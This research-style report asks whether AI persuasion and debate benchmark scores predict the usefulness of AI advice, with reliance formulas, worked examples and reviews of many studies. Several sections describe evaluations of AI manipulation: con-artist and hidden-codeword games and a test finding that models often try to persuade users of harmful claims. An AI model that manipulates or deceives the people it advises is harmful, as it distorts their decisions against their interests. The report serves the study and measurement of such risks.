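# Do persuasion and debate benchmark scores predict how useful an AI system's advice is?

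## What persuasion and debate scores measure, and what makes advice useful

Persuasion and debate benchmarks test how well an AI system argues. The systems are mostly large language models (LLMs), the programs that generate text for chatbots such as ChatGPT. A persuasion benchmark measures how well a model moves someone toward a position, and a debate benchmark measures how well it wins over a judge against an opponent. Developers run these tests largely because they worry about manipulation. But people also ask the same models for advice about money, health and work, and a model that argues well seems worth listening to. Advice is useful when the person who takes it decides better, or ends up better off, than they would have without it. Persuasion and debate scores don't measure this usefulness directly, so the question is whether they predict it.

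In at least one study of financial advice, the more appealing AI adviser was the worse one. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of an AI adviser on picking stocks. One had instructions to be extroverted and agreeable, the other to be conscientious and reserved. Each of 31 participants played an investor with a set profile (for example, a cautious one who wants regular dividends), discussed four stocks with the adviser, and ranked them by how much they wanted to buy them. A financial expert had scored the same stocks for the same profile. Participants were more willing to use the extroverted adviser (5.46 against 4.89 on a seven-point scale), but after talking to it, their rankings matched the expert's scores less closely (a correlation of 0.12, against 0.26 with the conscientious version, where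 1 would be a perfect match). The extroverted adviser tended to dwell on a stock's attractions and pass over serious drawbacks.

This was a small study with a small 2024 model, and neither adviser was very good. Willingness to use an adviser also isn't quite the same as being persuaded by it. The study therefore shows that an adviser's appeal can differ from its usefulness, but it gives very little evidence of how often this happens.

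### What the scores count

A persuasion score measures how far a model moves an audience's stated opinion, answer or action toward a position the experimenter told it to argue. The person or model being persuaded is called the persuadee. Researchers often use a simulated persuadee, which is another language model playing a person, because it is cheaper and because some tests, such as running a scam, would be hard to justify on people. Studies with human persuadees usually measure opinions on a numerical scale and compare them with a control group's. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes a British experiment with more than 42,000 participants in which conversations with models moved political attitudes by about 10 points out of 100.

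A debate score reflects how often judges prefer a model's side of an argument to an opponent's. The judge may be a person or an LLM judge, a language model that scores arguments or picks the winner. In a single-advocate protocol, also called consultancy, one system argues for an answer and nobody argues against it. This is closer to ordinary advice, which seldom involves an opponent.

An AI system's advice is useful to the extent that people decide or fare better with it than without it. A model that is right 90% of the time adds nothing for someone who would have got the same questions right anyway. People also have to act on the advice, and they may not do so even if they find the adviser convincing. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants judged AI advisers more convincing than human ones, but donations to charity did not differ between AI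 advice, human advice and no advice.

### Persuasion by reasons and manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes kinds of persuasion by how the influence works. In rational persuasion, the model is open about its goals and offers relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, so it succeeds only if the evidence holds up to the other person's scrutiny. In manipulation, the model bypasses or weakens that scrutiny by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) draws a similar distinction, with more weight on whether people authentically endorse their new beliefs, and acknowledges that harmful manipulation is hard to separate from legitimate influence.

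Manipulation is hard to define partly because no single criterion covers every case. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) examines the popular idea that manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. Guilt-tripping someone into a donation fits this definition. Peer pressure and charm can also be manipulative, but they don't seem to bypass reason. The definition also seems too broad, since people accept testimony without consciously reasoning about it, and testimony is usually harmless. This matters for advice, which often works because the listener trusts the source and doesn't check.

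Most persuasion scores don't distinguish manipulation from other ways of changing someone's mind. Akbulut and colleagues called their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because it counts a change in belief or behaviour however the model caused it. They tracked manipulative cues separately and found that the frequency of those cues did not consistently predict how many people changed their minds. They also distinguished process harm, which is the damage manipulation does to a person's ability to deliberate regardless of what happens next, from outcome harm, which occurs when the person ends up believing or doing something against their own interest.

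Neither distinction separates right answers from wrong ones. A model can argue honestly from evidence and still reach a mistaken conclusion, or use flattery to persuade someone to choose a sensible pension fund. Knowing that a model persuades with reasons is of some use, but it doesn't show whether the advice is accurate.

### Reliability, validity and rank correlation

Reliability, a term from psychology, is how consistently a test gives the same result when somebody repeats it or splits it in half. If each model has argued for 100 claims, for example, a researcher can divide the claims at random into two sets of fifty, score the models on each set, and measure how closely the two sets of scores agree. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine persuasion tests on the same fifteen models and counted a test as reliable if this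 split-half figure reached 0.80.

Different tests use different units, so researchers usually compare the order in which they place the models. A rank correlation is a number from −1 to 1 for how similar two orderings are, and Spearman's rho is the usual one. With n models and no ties, take the difference d between each model's two ranks, square the differences and add them up:

rho = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

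With four models, swapping the top two gives a rho of 0.8, and reversing the whole order gives −1. Rho is noisy when there are few models. Dementaviciute and colleagues put its standard error at about 0.27 for fifteen models when the true correlation is near zero, so an observed 0.3 could easily be due to chance.

Convergent validity is agreement between different tests meant to measure the same thing, and a correlation of 0.7 is a common reference value for it. Measurement noise lowers correlations, so the standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. If two tests each have a reliability of 0.8 and correlate at 0.4, the corrected correlation is 0.5. That is still well below 0.7, so noise alone would not explain the disagreement.

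Predictive validity is how well a test score forecasts a separately measured real outcome. Testing it for advice would mean ranking a set of models by persuasion or debate score, ranking the same models by how well people decide with their help, and correlating the two rankings. Nobody appears to have published that comparison. A persuasion or debate test could be very reliable and agree with similar tests, yet still not predict how well people decide. If the rankings did correlate, the reason might be general capability, a model's overall strength on tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following, which may raise both its persuasion score and the accuracy of its advice. The persuasion score might then add no predictive information beyond an ordinary exam score.

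### Adviser-judge experiments and appropriate reliance

Psychologists' standard set-up for studying advice, the judge-advisor framework, predates chatbots. A "judge" answers a question, receives advice, and then gives a final answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common measures of how much advice changes the judge's answer. The switch fraction is how often judges drop their first answer for the adviser's. The weight of advice, used for numerical estimates, is how far the judge's estimate moves toward the adviser's.

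The switch fraction, which this report calls the adoption rate, is the share of disagreements between user and adviser in which the user switches to the adviser's answer. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance in the same way, as the probability that people choose the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own choice. The restriction to disagreements is important because it excludes cases where user and system agreed from the start. The agreement fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the share of all decisions that match the system's, includes those cases.

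Adopting advice isn't good or bad in itself. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and distinguished trust, reliance and appropriate reliance. Trust is an attitude toward the system, and reliance is taking its advice. Appropriate reliance is telling right advice from wrong and acting on the difference. Trust ratings are a poor measure of appropriate reliance. So is simple compliance, because a user who accepts everything from a fairly accurate system will get good results without judging the advice.

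When user and adviser disagree on a question with two options, exactly one of them is right, which leaves four possible outcomes. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets them out under these names:

| | User switches to the advice | User keeps own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser right, user wrong | Correct AI reliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Adviser wrong, user right | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

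The top row gives p_c, the share of right advice that users adopt, and the bottom row gives p_w, the share of wrong advice that they adopt. Discernment is the difference, p_c − p_w. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) uses the ratio p_c/p_w, which is useful below.

An intervention can make people follow advice more often without making them better at telling right advice from wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which adding written explanations to AI advice improved the overall measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on whether participants followed the advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. When the AI was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them.

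Discernment also depends on what the user already knows. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave students two-option questions in physics, probability and logic, then had GPT-4.5 argue for an assigned answer in a short chat. The first conversation covered a question the student had answered confidently. Students who disagreed with the model switched to its answer 84% of the time when it was right and 57% of the time when it was wrong, pooled over two experiments, which is a discernment of 27 points. On the questions where they had been least sure, students in the first experiment adopted 76% of right answers and 82% of wrong ones, a difference small enough to be chance. People presumably want advice most on questions they are unsure about.

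### The arithmetic of taking advice

*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), which reports a pension-choice experiment with 400 South Korean employees, starts from the premise that accurate advice helps, and inaccurate advice matters, only if people act on it. For questions with two options, this can be written as a formula.

Let b be the probability that the user is right unaided, and a the probability that the adviser is right. Assume for now that their errors are independent, and that a user who hears the adviser agree sticks with the shared answer. The user can then end up right in three ways:

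- Both were right, with probability ab.
- The user was right, the adviser was wrong, and the user held firm, with probability b(1 − a)(1 − p_w).
- The user was wrong, the adviser was right, and the user switched, with probability (1 − b)a·p_c.

Adding these up and simplifying gives

final accuracy = b + a(1 − b)p_c − (1 − a)b·p_w

The second term is the gain from right advice and the third is the loss from wrong advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model but calls p_c the "hit rate" and p_w the "false alarm rate".

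If the user can't tell good advice from bad, both rates equal some common value p, and the formula reduces to b + p(a − b). Here p measures only persuasiveness, and it multiplies the gap between adviser and user. More persuasion therefore leads to more right answers if the adviser is better informed than the user, and more wrong answers if the adviser is worse informed.

Take a user who is right 60% of the time alone, and three advisers:

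| Adviser | a | p_c | p_w | Adoption rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 75% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 73.5% |
| Y | 75% | 70% | 20% | 53% | 78% |
| Z | 50% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 51% |

For Y the sum is 0.6 + (0.75 × 0.4 × 0.7) − (0.25 × 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.6 + 0.21 − 0.03 = 0.78. Y is the least persuasive adviser but helps its users most. X is right as often as Y, but its users accept all its answers, including the wrong ones. Guo and colleagues suggest that a human and an AI working together should at least do better than either would alone. Here the adviser alone scores 75%, and only Y's users beat that, while Z's users would have done better without advice.

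In a typical persuasion test, the experimenter assigns the positions, so each adviser argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer half the time. If X, Y and Z took this test with the same user, X and Z would each win 90% of disagreements and Y would win 40%. The scores don't reflect how often each adviser is right when it chooses its own position. X and Z would therefore tie however many people were tested, even though their benefit to the user differs by 22.5 points. A debate test with assigned sides has the same limitation, because it doesn't measure which side the model would have chosen.

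In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take a quiz for money while chatting with a persuader who was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers complied with Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders who could earn money for succeeding. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. With human persuaders, the figures were 78.0% and 62.4%.

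Average the two halves and accuracy comes to about 68.8% with Claude and 70.2% with the humans, so the stronger persuader looks like the slightly worse adviser. But the even split was a choice of the experimenters. Weight the halves differently and Claude's users overtake people working alone once it is right about 55% of the time, and overtake the human-advised group at about 62%. If both kinds of adviser were right 90% of the time, Claude's users would lead by roughly 80% to 76%. The persuasion result is identical throughout. (This reweighting assumes that people would treat a more accurate adviser no differently. Jones and colleagues found that people do adjust to an adviser's track record if they learn the correct answers as they go, but not if they don't.)

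The formula also shows how much discernment a user needs. Advice helps on balance when p_c/p_w is larger than the user's odds of being right divided by the adviser's odds. The user above has odds of 1.5 (60 to 40). With an adviser whose odds are 3, like X or Y, the threshold is 0.5, so advice fails to help only if the user is at least twice as likely to accept wrong advice as correct advice. With an adviser that guesses at random, like Z, the threshold is 1.5. The students' first-conversation rates, 84% and 57%, give a ratio of 1.47, so people with that much discernment would roughly break even with Z, even on questions they felt sure about.

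### When the assumptions fail

Some of the assumptions are easy to relax. With more than two options, the user and adviser can give different wrong answers. Switching from one to the other still leaves the user wrong, so both rates should exclude those cases. Conversation may also lead a user to rethink an answer the adviser endorsed. And the formula treats all errors as equally serious, which suits a quiz but not medicine, where one bad decision can outweigh many good ones.

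These results depend most on the assumption that the user's and the adviser's errors are independent. A question that is hard for a person will often be hard for a model too, and correlated errors make disagreements rarer. Let k be the amount by which the chance of both being right exceeds ab. The chance of each kind of disagreement then falls by k, and final accuracy falls by k(p_c − p_w). X's and Z's users have no discernment (p_c = p_w), so their accuracy remains b + p(a − b) whatever the correlation. At k = 0.09, which is a correlation between errors of about 0.42, Y's users drop to 73.5%, level with X's. At the extreme, where the adviser errs only on questions that the user also gets wrong, Y's users drop to 70.5% and X is the better adviser. Y's advantage comes from users keeping their right answers when it makes a mistake, and in this case they have no right answers to keep on those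 questions.

The data in Berger and colleagues suggest a milder correlation than that, at least for the tasks they covered. They pooled ten datasets on problems such as skin cancer, deepfake videos and criminal rearrest, in which the AI was right 77% of the time. It disagreed with the person and was right in 21% of cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13%. Those shares imply that people were right about 69% of the time alone and that the correlation between errors was around 0.15. They also make the independence assumption unnecessary, because the observed disagreements can go straight into the sum. People adopted 34% of the right dissenting advice and 20% of the wrong, so the gain is 0.21 × 0.34 − 0.13 × 0.20, or about 4.5 points. (The paper's separate estimates of accuracy with and without advice point to something nearer 3, so the figure is rough.)

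Either way, these people would have scored higher, at 77%, if they had always followed the advice. Their advisers mostly gave a label or a probability without arguing for it, and a more persuasive adviser would have helped users this stubborn.

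## How benchmarks turn arguments into scores

In the formula above, persuasiveness is the share of disagreements that an adviser wins. Few benchmarks report that share. Most report a less direct measure, such as a shift in support for a policy, a grade that one model gives another, or a rating calculated from debate wins. To interpret any of these numbers, a reader needs to know what the researchers told the model to do, whom it argued with, and what outcome they recorded.

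### Attitude change in people

The most direct persuasion tests try to persuade people and compare them with a control group. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments of this kind with 19,145 participants. The policy questions were whether to raise the US federal minimum wage to $15 an hour and whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that states charge their residents.

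The researchers told each model which side to argue. In the second experiment, this was always the side the participant had rejected beforehand. In some conversations they simply told the model to persuade, and in others they used an "information prompt" to tell it to rely on information. A typical participant wrote 68 words over seven turns, while the model wrote more than 600. Immediately afterwards, participants rated the policy on a five-point scale. The researchers converted each rating to 1 if the participant supported the model's side at all and 0 otherwise. The score is the difference between the averages for people who chatted and for a control group, most of whom watched an unrelated video, statistically adjusted for differences between participants.

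By this measure, the models in the first experiment raised support for the college-fees policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. When they argued against the higher minimum wage, they shifted opinion by 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for a video. The minimum-wage video failed to display, so the researchers adapted its figure from an earlier study. These gaps don't show that the models argued better, because a chat gives people much more material than a one-minute video. They are still relevant to the risk that someone could use a model to sway voters, which is what Chen and colleagues say the score measures.

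The second experiment, in November 2025, put Claude Sonnet 4.5 first with a shift of 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8). The paper describes this order as stable, and it did hold on both policies. It did not hold across the two prompts:

| Shift in percentage points | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
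| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.4. This is weak evidence because it comes from only four models, with standard errors of 2 to 5 points. But GPT-4.1 also did worse with the information prompt in the first experiment (12.7 points against 17.1), where the estimates were more precise. The score therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and people who ask a chatbot for advice don't normally use either prompt.

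Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies. Urging a specific action, such as phoning a state representative, was associated with larger shifts in opinion. Admitting uncertainty or trade-offs was associated with smaller shifts, and citing sources and numbers had almost no association with their size. These are only correlations, and a model may hedge because the participant is already resisting. Still, a good adviser often has to admit uncertainty, and this test gives no credit for that. In one conversation about the minimum wage, Claude refused to persuade and discussed both sides instead. The researchers noted this as an exception to near-perfect compliance, but it might have been the better answer for someone who wanted advice.

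### Simulated persuadees

*Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models persuade simulated people, called "clients". Each client has a profile of personality traits and speaking style that the tested model can't see. In 500 of the 690 cases, the model has to change the client's mind about an opinion from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post a view and mark the replies that changed it. Another 90 are counselling sessions, in which the model tries to improve the client's outlook, and 100 are everyday requests, such as asking for a lift to the airport.

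The client speaks first, and the two then exchange messages for three rounds. DeepSeek-v3.2, which also plays the client, grades the conversation on nine-point scales for quality, how well the arguments suited the client, and persuasive effect. Average effect scores for ten models ranged from 4.05 (Qwen3-8B) to 5.79 (GPT-5.1). These averages don't show how much a model's rank can differ between tasks. Qwen3-80B-A3B, for example, came ninth at changing opinions and first at counselling. Effect scores rose by 18% on average when the models could see the client's profile.

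Han and colleagues checked the judge and the client separately. Given pairs of real Reddit exchanges, one in which the poster's view changed and one in which it didn't, the judge would score the successful one higher about 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This test was fairly easy because the judge could read the poster's reaction. When the simulated client wrote the last reply in the poster's place, the figure fell to 67%. This suggests that the judge can recognise a change of mind, but the client only roughly predicts when a real person would change theirs.

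They also ran a small study in which one persuader model talked to five people and to simulated versions of them. The effect scores from the two sets of conversations correlated at 0.45. Because only one persuader took part, the study can't show whether people would rank the ten models the same way the simulated clients did.

Han and colleagues present their Ψ-Bench score as a measure of how well a model offers suggestions and guidance that fit the user. That makes the benchmark closer to a test of advice than most persuasion tests are. But in the opinion cases, the model has to oppose the client's initial view even if it is sensible, and no part of the grade depends on whether the client was right to change their mind.

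### Scored text, games and attempts

Some benchmarks score a piece of text without any conversation. Singh, Singla and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, built PersuasionBench from company tweets and measured persuasion by likes. They paired similar tweets that the same account had posted within 45 days of each other but that had drawn different numbers of likes. In the main writing task, a model has to write a better version of the less popular tweet. The researchers trained a second model, which they call an oracle, on the whole set of tweets. It judges which versions would do best, and those judgments determine each model's rating.

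Likes are a weak sign of persuasion, since people can enjoy an advert without changing their minds. One result in the study does matter for advice. After training on this data, a model with 13 billion parameters, small by current standards, scored higher than GPT-4. Singh and colleagues argue from this that laws that regulate models by computing power will miss some persuasive ones. If the result holds, training can also raise a persuasion score without an equal gain in general capability. However, the oracle started from the same base model as the winner and had the same kind of training, so the winner may have scored higher partly because its style was similar to the oracle's.

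Games with fixed rules can be scored without relying on a judge's taste. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist trying to get money from another model. The score is how often it gets paid and how much it extracts. In MakeMeSay, a model has to get its partner to say a secret codeword without the partner guessing what the word is. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, object that such games are narrow and artificial, and that they assume language models are good stand-ins for people, which many researchers dispute. A high score also means that the model is good at misleading its partner, which is undesirable in an adviser.

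Kowal and colleagues built the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE) to measure whether a model tries to persuade, regardless of whether it succeeds. The researchers tell a model to convince a simulated user of a statement, which the user initially believes at a level between 0 and 20 out of 100. After each message, an evaluator model decides whether the message was an attempt to persuade, and a separate tool flags refusals. The result is the rate of attempts for each type of topic, from plain facts and harmless opinions to conspiracy theories and serious crimes.

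In APE, many leading models were often willing to argue for harmful positions. The researchers see this as a gap in the models' safeguards and argue that a failed attempt to persuade one person still matters because the same message might persuade someone else. APE gives people seeking advice some indication of whether a model would argue for anything its operator told it to, but it doesn't measure how good the model's advice is without such an instruction.

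### Debate matches and ratings

Debate benchmarks have models argue against each other. In *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates*, Moniri, Hassani and Dobriban (2024) had nine models debate 25 open questions, such as whether alternative energy can replace fossil fuels. Each pair debated each question twice, swapping sides and speaking order the second time. GPT-4 read the transcripts and chose the winners. Its instructions listed clarity, factual support, rebuttals, consistency and persuasiveness, among other criteria. A model won a question only if it won both debates.

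Reversing the roles is necessary because one side of a question may be easier to argue, and because a judge may favour whoever speaks first or last. It removes these effects from the comparison between the two models, but it can leave few topics with a winner. Llama-2-70b and GPT-3.5 tied on 22 of their 25 topics. In those debates, the side or the speaking order probably mattered more to the judge than which model was arguing.

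Many tournaments convert wins into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each competitor a single strength, R, and on the scale most leaderboards use, the probability that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

The fitting procedure finds the ratings that make the observed wins and losses most likely. Win probabilities depend only on the gaps between ratings, so adding 100 points to every rating would not change them. Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same curve, and so does the competitive part of PersuasionBench, where GPT-4o led GPT-4 by 38 points. Dividing −38 by 400 gives −0.095, and 10 to that power is about 0.80, so GPT-4o's probability of beating GPT-4 is 1/(1 + 0.80), or 55%. Its 160-point lead over GPT-3.5 gives about 71%.

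A clear lead on a leaderboard can therefore mean winning only slightly more than half the time. The rating model also uses one strength to explain a competitor's results against every opponent and on every topic. A competitor that is excellent on health and poor on finance gets a score somewhere in between, which would mislead anyone who wants advice on finance.

Human judges can produce debate scores too, usually as a panel. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, debate 20 experienced human debaters in 100 six-turn Oxford-style debates. Five people rated each anonymised debate, naming a winner and scoring each debater from 0 to 100 on 11 qualities. The model's win rate was 51.2%, effectively a tie over 100 debates, and it ranked 6th of 21 on mean score. The human rankings are less certain than the model's because each human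 debater took part in only about five debates. Current models are much stronger than Llama 3.1, so the result is best read as a minimum for what AI debaters can do.

The model generally beat its opponents on presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality. On most matters of substance, including evidence and originality, it was level with them. Belluzzo and colleagues also found that raters' own opinions tended to move toward the side they had named as the winner, whether a person or the model had argued it. Winning a debate and changing minds therefore seem to go together, at least among people who have just judged one. (The raters may have been moved by the better case, or may have adjusted their views to fit their verdict.)

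### How LLM judges compare with people

Human panels are slow and expensive, so most debate benchmarks rely on LLM judges. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison of LLM and human ratings of debate speeches. In the study, 23 models rated 631 opening speeches from 1 to 5, as 15 people had already done for each speech. Some models agreed with individual human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another. Larger models generally ranked the speeches more like people did, but there were exceptions, and some advanced models did worse than expected.

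Strong LLM judges agreed with people on rankings but gave speeches lower scores, especially machine-written ones. One of the best judges, Qwen-72B, gave human experts' speeches about 4, as people did, but gave speeches by the early model GPT-2 about 1.5, almost two points below the average score people gave them. A raw score from an LLM judge therefore isn't interchangeable with a human score, even when both would pick the same winner.

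Sternlicht and colleagues then had five of the best LLM judges rate new speeches by GPT-4.1, and all five rated them above the human experts' speeches. No people rated the new speeches, so the result only shows how LLM judges rate them. Human audiences may well prefer them too, but the judges' earlier agreement with human raters was on much older machine-written text and doesn't guarantee agreement here.

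The order of speakers can affect how a model judges a whole debate. Liu, Liu and He (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to name the winners of online debates that an audience had voted on. GPT-4 matched the audience 86% of the time, compared with 77% and 79% for two of the researchers, who each judged 75 debates. But always choosing the last speaker would have matched the audience 68% of the time. When the researchers balanced the debates so that the last speaker won exactly half, GPT-3.5 still chose the last speaker in about 64% of them (with the sides labelled A and B). Both models also tended to favour the side listed second in the prompt.

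Human judges also have order biases. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports an experiment in which people judged debates with a known right answer. They chose the correct side 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so they favoured the opening speaker, while the two GPT models favoured the closing one. Speaking order could change which model wins, and whether it helps to speak first or second could depend on who is judging.

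One way to reduce the problem is to have both debaters write at the same time, so that neither can answer the other within a round. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) did this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They also showed the arguments in both orders and limited each turn to 100 words. The word limit helps with length bias, the tendency to prefer longer answers.

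*Polyrating* (2024) measures both biases in rating points, using ordinary chatbot answers instead of debates. Position bias shifted ratings by about 38 points with an LLM judge, as much as GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4 in the example above. Length bias shifted them by 48 points with LLM judges and 41 with people. *MTalk-Bench* (2025) similarly found that LLM judges of spoken dialogue leaned toward longer responses by 17.3% and people by 12.9%. Replacing the LLM with a human panel would therefore reduce length bias only a little. A larger panel wouldn't remove it either, because averaging cancels individual quirks but not a preference most judges share.

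The choice of judge can also affect how models rank. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) describes a tournament among 20 debaters where changing the judge changed some of the final rankings. The LLM judges were also overconfident, while the human judges were underconfident. A model that agrees with human judges on short texts may not agree with them on long ones. The leading models of early 2025 struggled to reproduce human judges' results on the 32 full-length British parliamentary-style debates in *DebateBench* (2025).

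### Why agreement with human preferences is limited evidence

The best evidence that debate scores measure something of general interest comes from Moniri and colleagues, who compared their debate ranking of nine models with Chatbot Arena's. Visitors to that website type a question, see answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer. The distance between the two rankings was 0.0833 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (fully reversed), which means they ordered three of the 36 pairs of models differently. Three student volunteers who judged the debates between one pair of models agreed with GPT-4's verdicts 81% of the time.

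This is evidence of convergent validity. An automated debate tournament ranked the models in nearly the same order as a large number of human votes did, which would be unlikely if the judge chose arbitrarily. However, the test was easy because the nine models differed so much in strength. GPT-4 beat six of the other eight by at least 21 topics to none. Almost any sensible test would rank GPT-4 above Vicuna-7b, a small early chatbot, and general capability could explain most of the agreement. Today's leading models are much closer in strength, and people choosing an adviser usually choose among them.

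Even perfect agreement with Chatbot Arena would not show that a benchmark measures usefulness. Visitors vote after reading two answers but before acting on either. Someone who asks which of two pensions to choose may not learn for decades which answer was better, and is probably asking because they can't judge the pensions themselves. Their vote records which answer seemed better at the time. Votes are somewhat related to accuracy, since people do notice many mistakes, but the relationship is likely to be weakest on the questions where people most need help.

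The two measures could also agree partly because they share faults. If human voters and LLM judges both prefer longer answers, a wordy model will rise in both rankings. Moniri and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, writing that weak judges and human voters will both reward models for seeming factual, even when they aren't. When they asked GPT-4 for the main reasons behind its verdicts, clarity and coherence decided the most debates. They still defend the method for everyday conversation because they consider persuasiveness the key ability people look for in a chatbot. People may choose chatbots this way, but that doesn't show that they benefit from it.

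### Tests built to measure danger

Whether a high score is good or bad depends on who built the test. Moniri and colleagues treat a high debate score as a sign of a capable model, and Han and colleagues treat a high persuasion score as progress toward better assistants. Chen and colleagues, however, treat large attitude shifts as a threat to democracy, and OpenAI built its con-artist and codeword games to find out how manipulative its models could be.

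Safety policy is one reason there are so many tests of the second kind, although developers and regulators disagree about how much weight persuasion deserves. OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks and weapons in its first Preparedness Framework, its policy for catastrophic risks. It removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, saying it would deal with the risk by other means, such as investigating misuse and banning the use of its products for political campaigning. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes settings. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it to assess their most powerful models for four risks, including harmful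 manipulation.

These purposes affect how researchers design the tests. To find out how much damage a model could do if someone misused it, researchers can reasonably assign it a position, order it to persuade, and look for the prompt that works best. A developer may also have good reason to lower its model's persuasion score. Training the model to set out both sides when told to push one would lower the score and might improve the model's advice.

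## Whether persuasion tests agree with one another and with what people do

If persuasiveness were a single ability, these differences in design wouldn't matter much. A model that could change minds about the minimum wage could also talk someone into eating less meat, and its score on one test would predict fairly well how persuasive its advice would be on another subject. Researchers can check this by running several tests on the same models and comparing the rankings.

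### Nine tests on the same fifteen models

The broadest such comparison so far is by Dementaviciute and colleagues, mentioned earlier. They adapted nine published automated tests to a shared set-up and ran them on fifteen models, from the small Llama-3.2-3B to frontier models such as Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-4o was the judge, and GPT-4.1-mini played the persuadee in every test that needed one. Using the same persuadee throughout removes a problem with three of the original tests, in which each model tried to persuade a copy of itself and could score badly just because that copy was hard to persuade.

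The rankings had little in common. Seven models came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two tests and last on another. Over the eight tests that proved reliable, the mean rank correlation between pairs was 0.25, and the highest was 0.73. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.25 means that two tests put two randomly chosen models in the same order about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance and about 75% at the reference value of 0.7. The interval for the mean correlation, allowing for the choice of models, runs from 0.00 to 0.50, which is still below 0.7.

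Noise explains little of the disagreement. The eight tests had split-half reliabilities between 0.82 and 0.99, so any two of them could have correlated at 0.86 or more if they measured the same thing. Correcting for noise raised the mean correlation only to 0.29. The researchers also repeated four of the tests with a different judge or persuadee, and the new rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.73 to 0.99.

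The ninth test, in which a model defends a wrong answer in a group debate, fell short on reliability, at 0.74. The researchers had capped each message at 512 tokens (a few hundred words). Removing the cap made the test more reliable, but the new ranking of models correlated with the old one at only 0.21. The cap was apparently enough to change the models' order.

A reliable score can also hide disagreement within a test. In the test about eating less meat, each model talks to two simulated people, one easier to persuade than the other. The combined score was reliable, but the models' rankings with one person correlated at −0.30 with their rankings with the other.

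Most of the agreement came from the weaker models, since most tests ranked the smallest ones near the bottom. The mean correlation was 0.35 among the ten models the researchers ran on their own machines and 0.00 among the five frontier models. Because there are only five frontier models and they are closer to each other in capability, noise probably matters more among them than the reliability figures for all fifteen suggest. Still, the tests produced no consistent ranking of the models people are most likely to ask for advice.

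### Ability and willingness to persuade

Dementaviciute and colleagues sorted the tests by whether success requires manipulating the persuadee. They also measured each model's general capability, using one test of knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) and one of instruction-following (IFEval), and correlated it with each persuasion ranking:

| Test | What the model has to do | Type | Correlation with capability |
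|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Raise support for a claim about a social or political issue | Rational | 0.90 |
| Rationale | Justify choosing one argument over another | Rational | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Talk someone into eating less meat | Rational | 0.63 |
| Rewrite Text | Make a human-written text more persuasive | Rational | 0.58 |
| MakeMeSay | Get someone to say a codeword without noticing | Manipulative | 0.58 |
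| Benign Request | Win over someone who resists a harmless request | Rational | 0.50 |
| MakeMePay | Con someone into handing over money | Manipulative | −0.04 |
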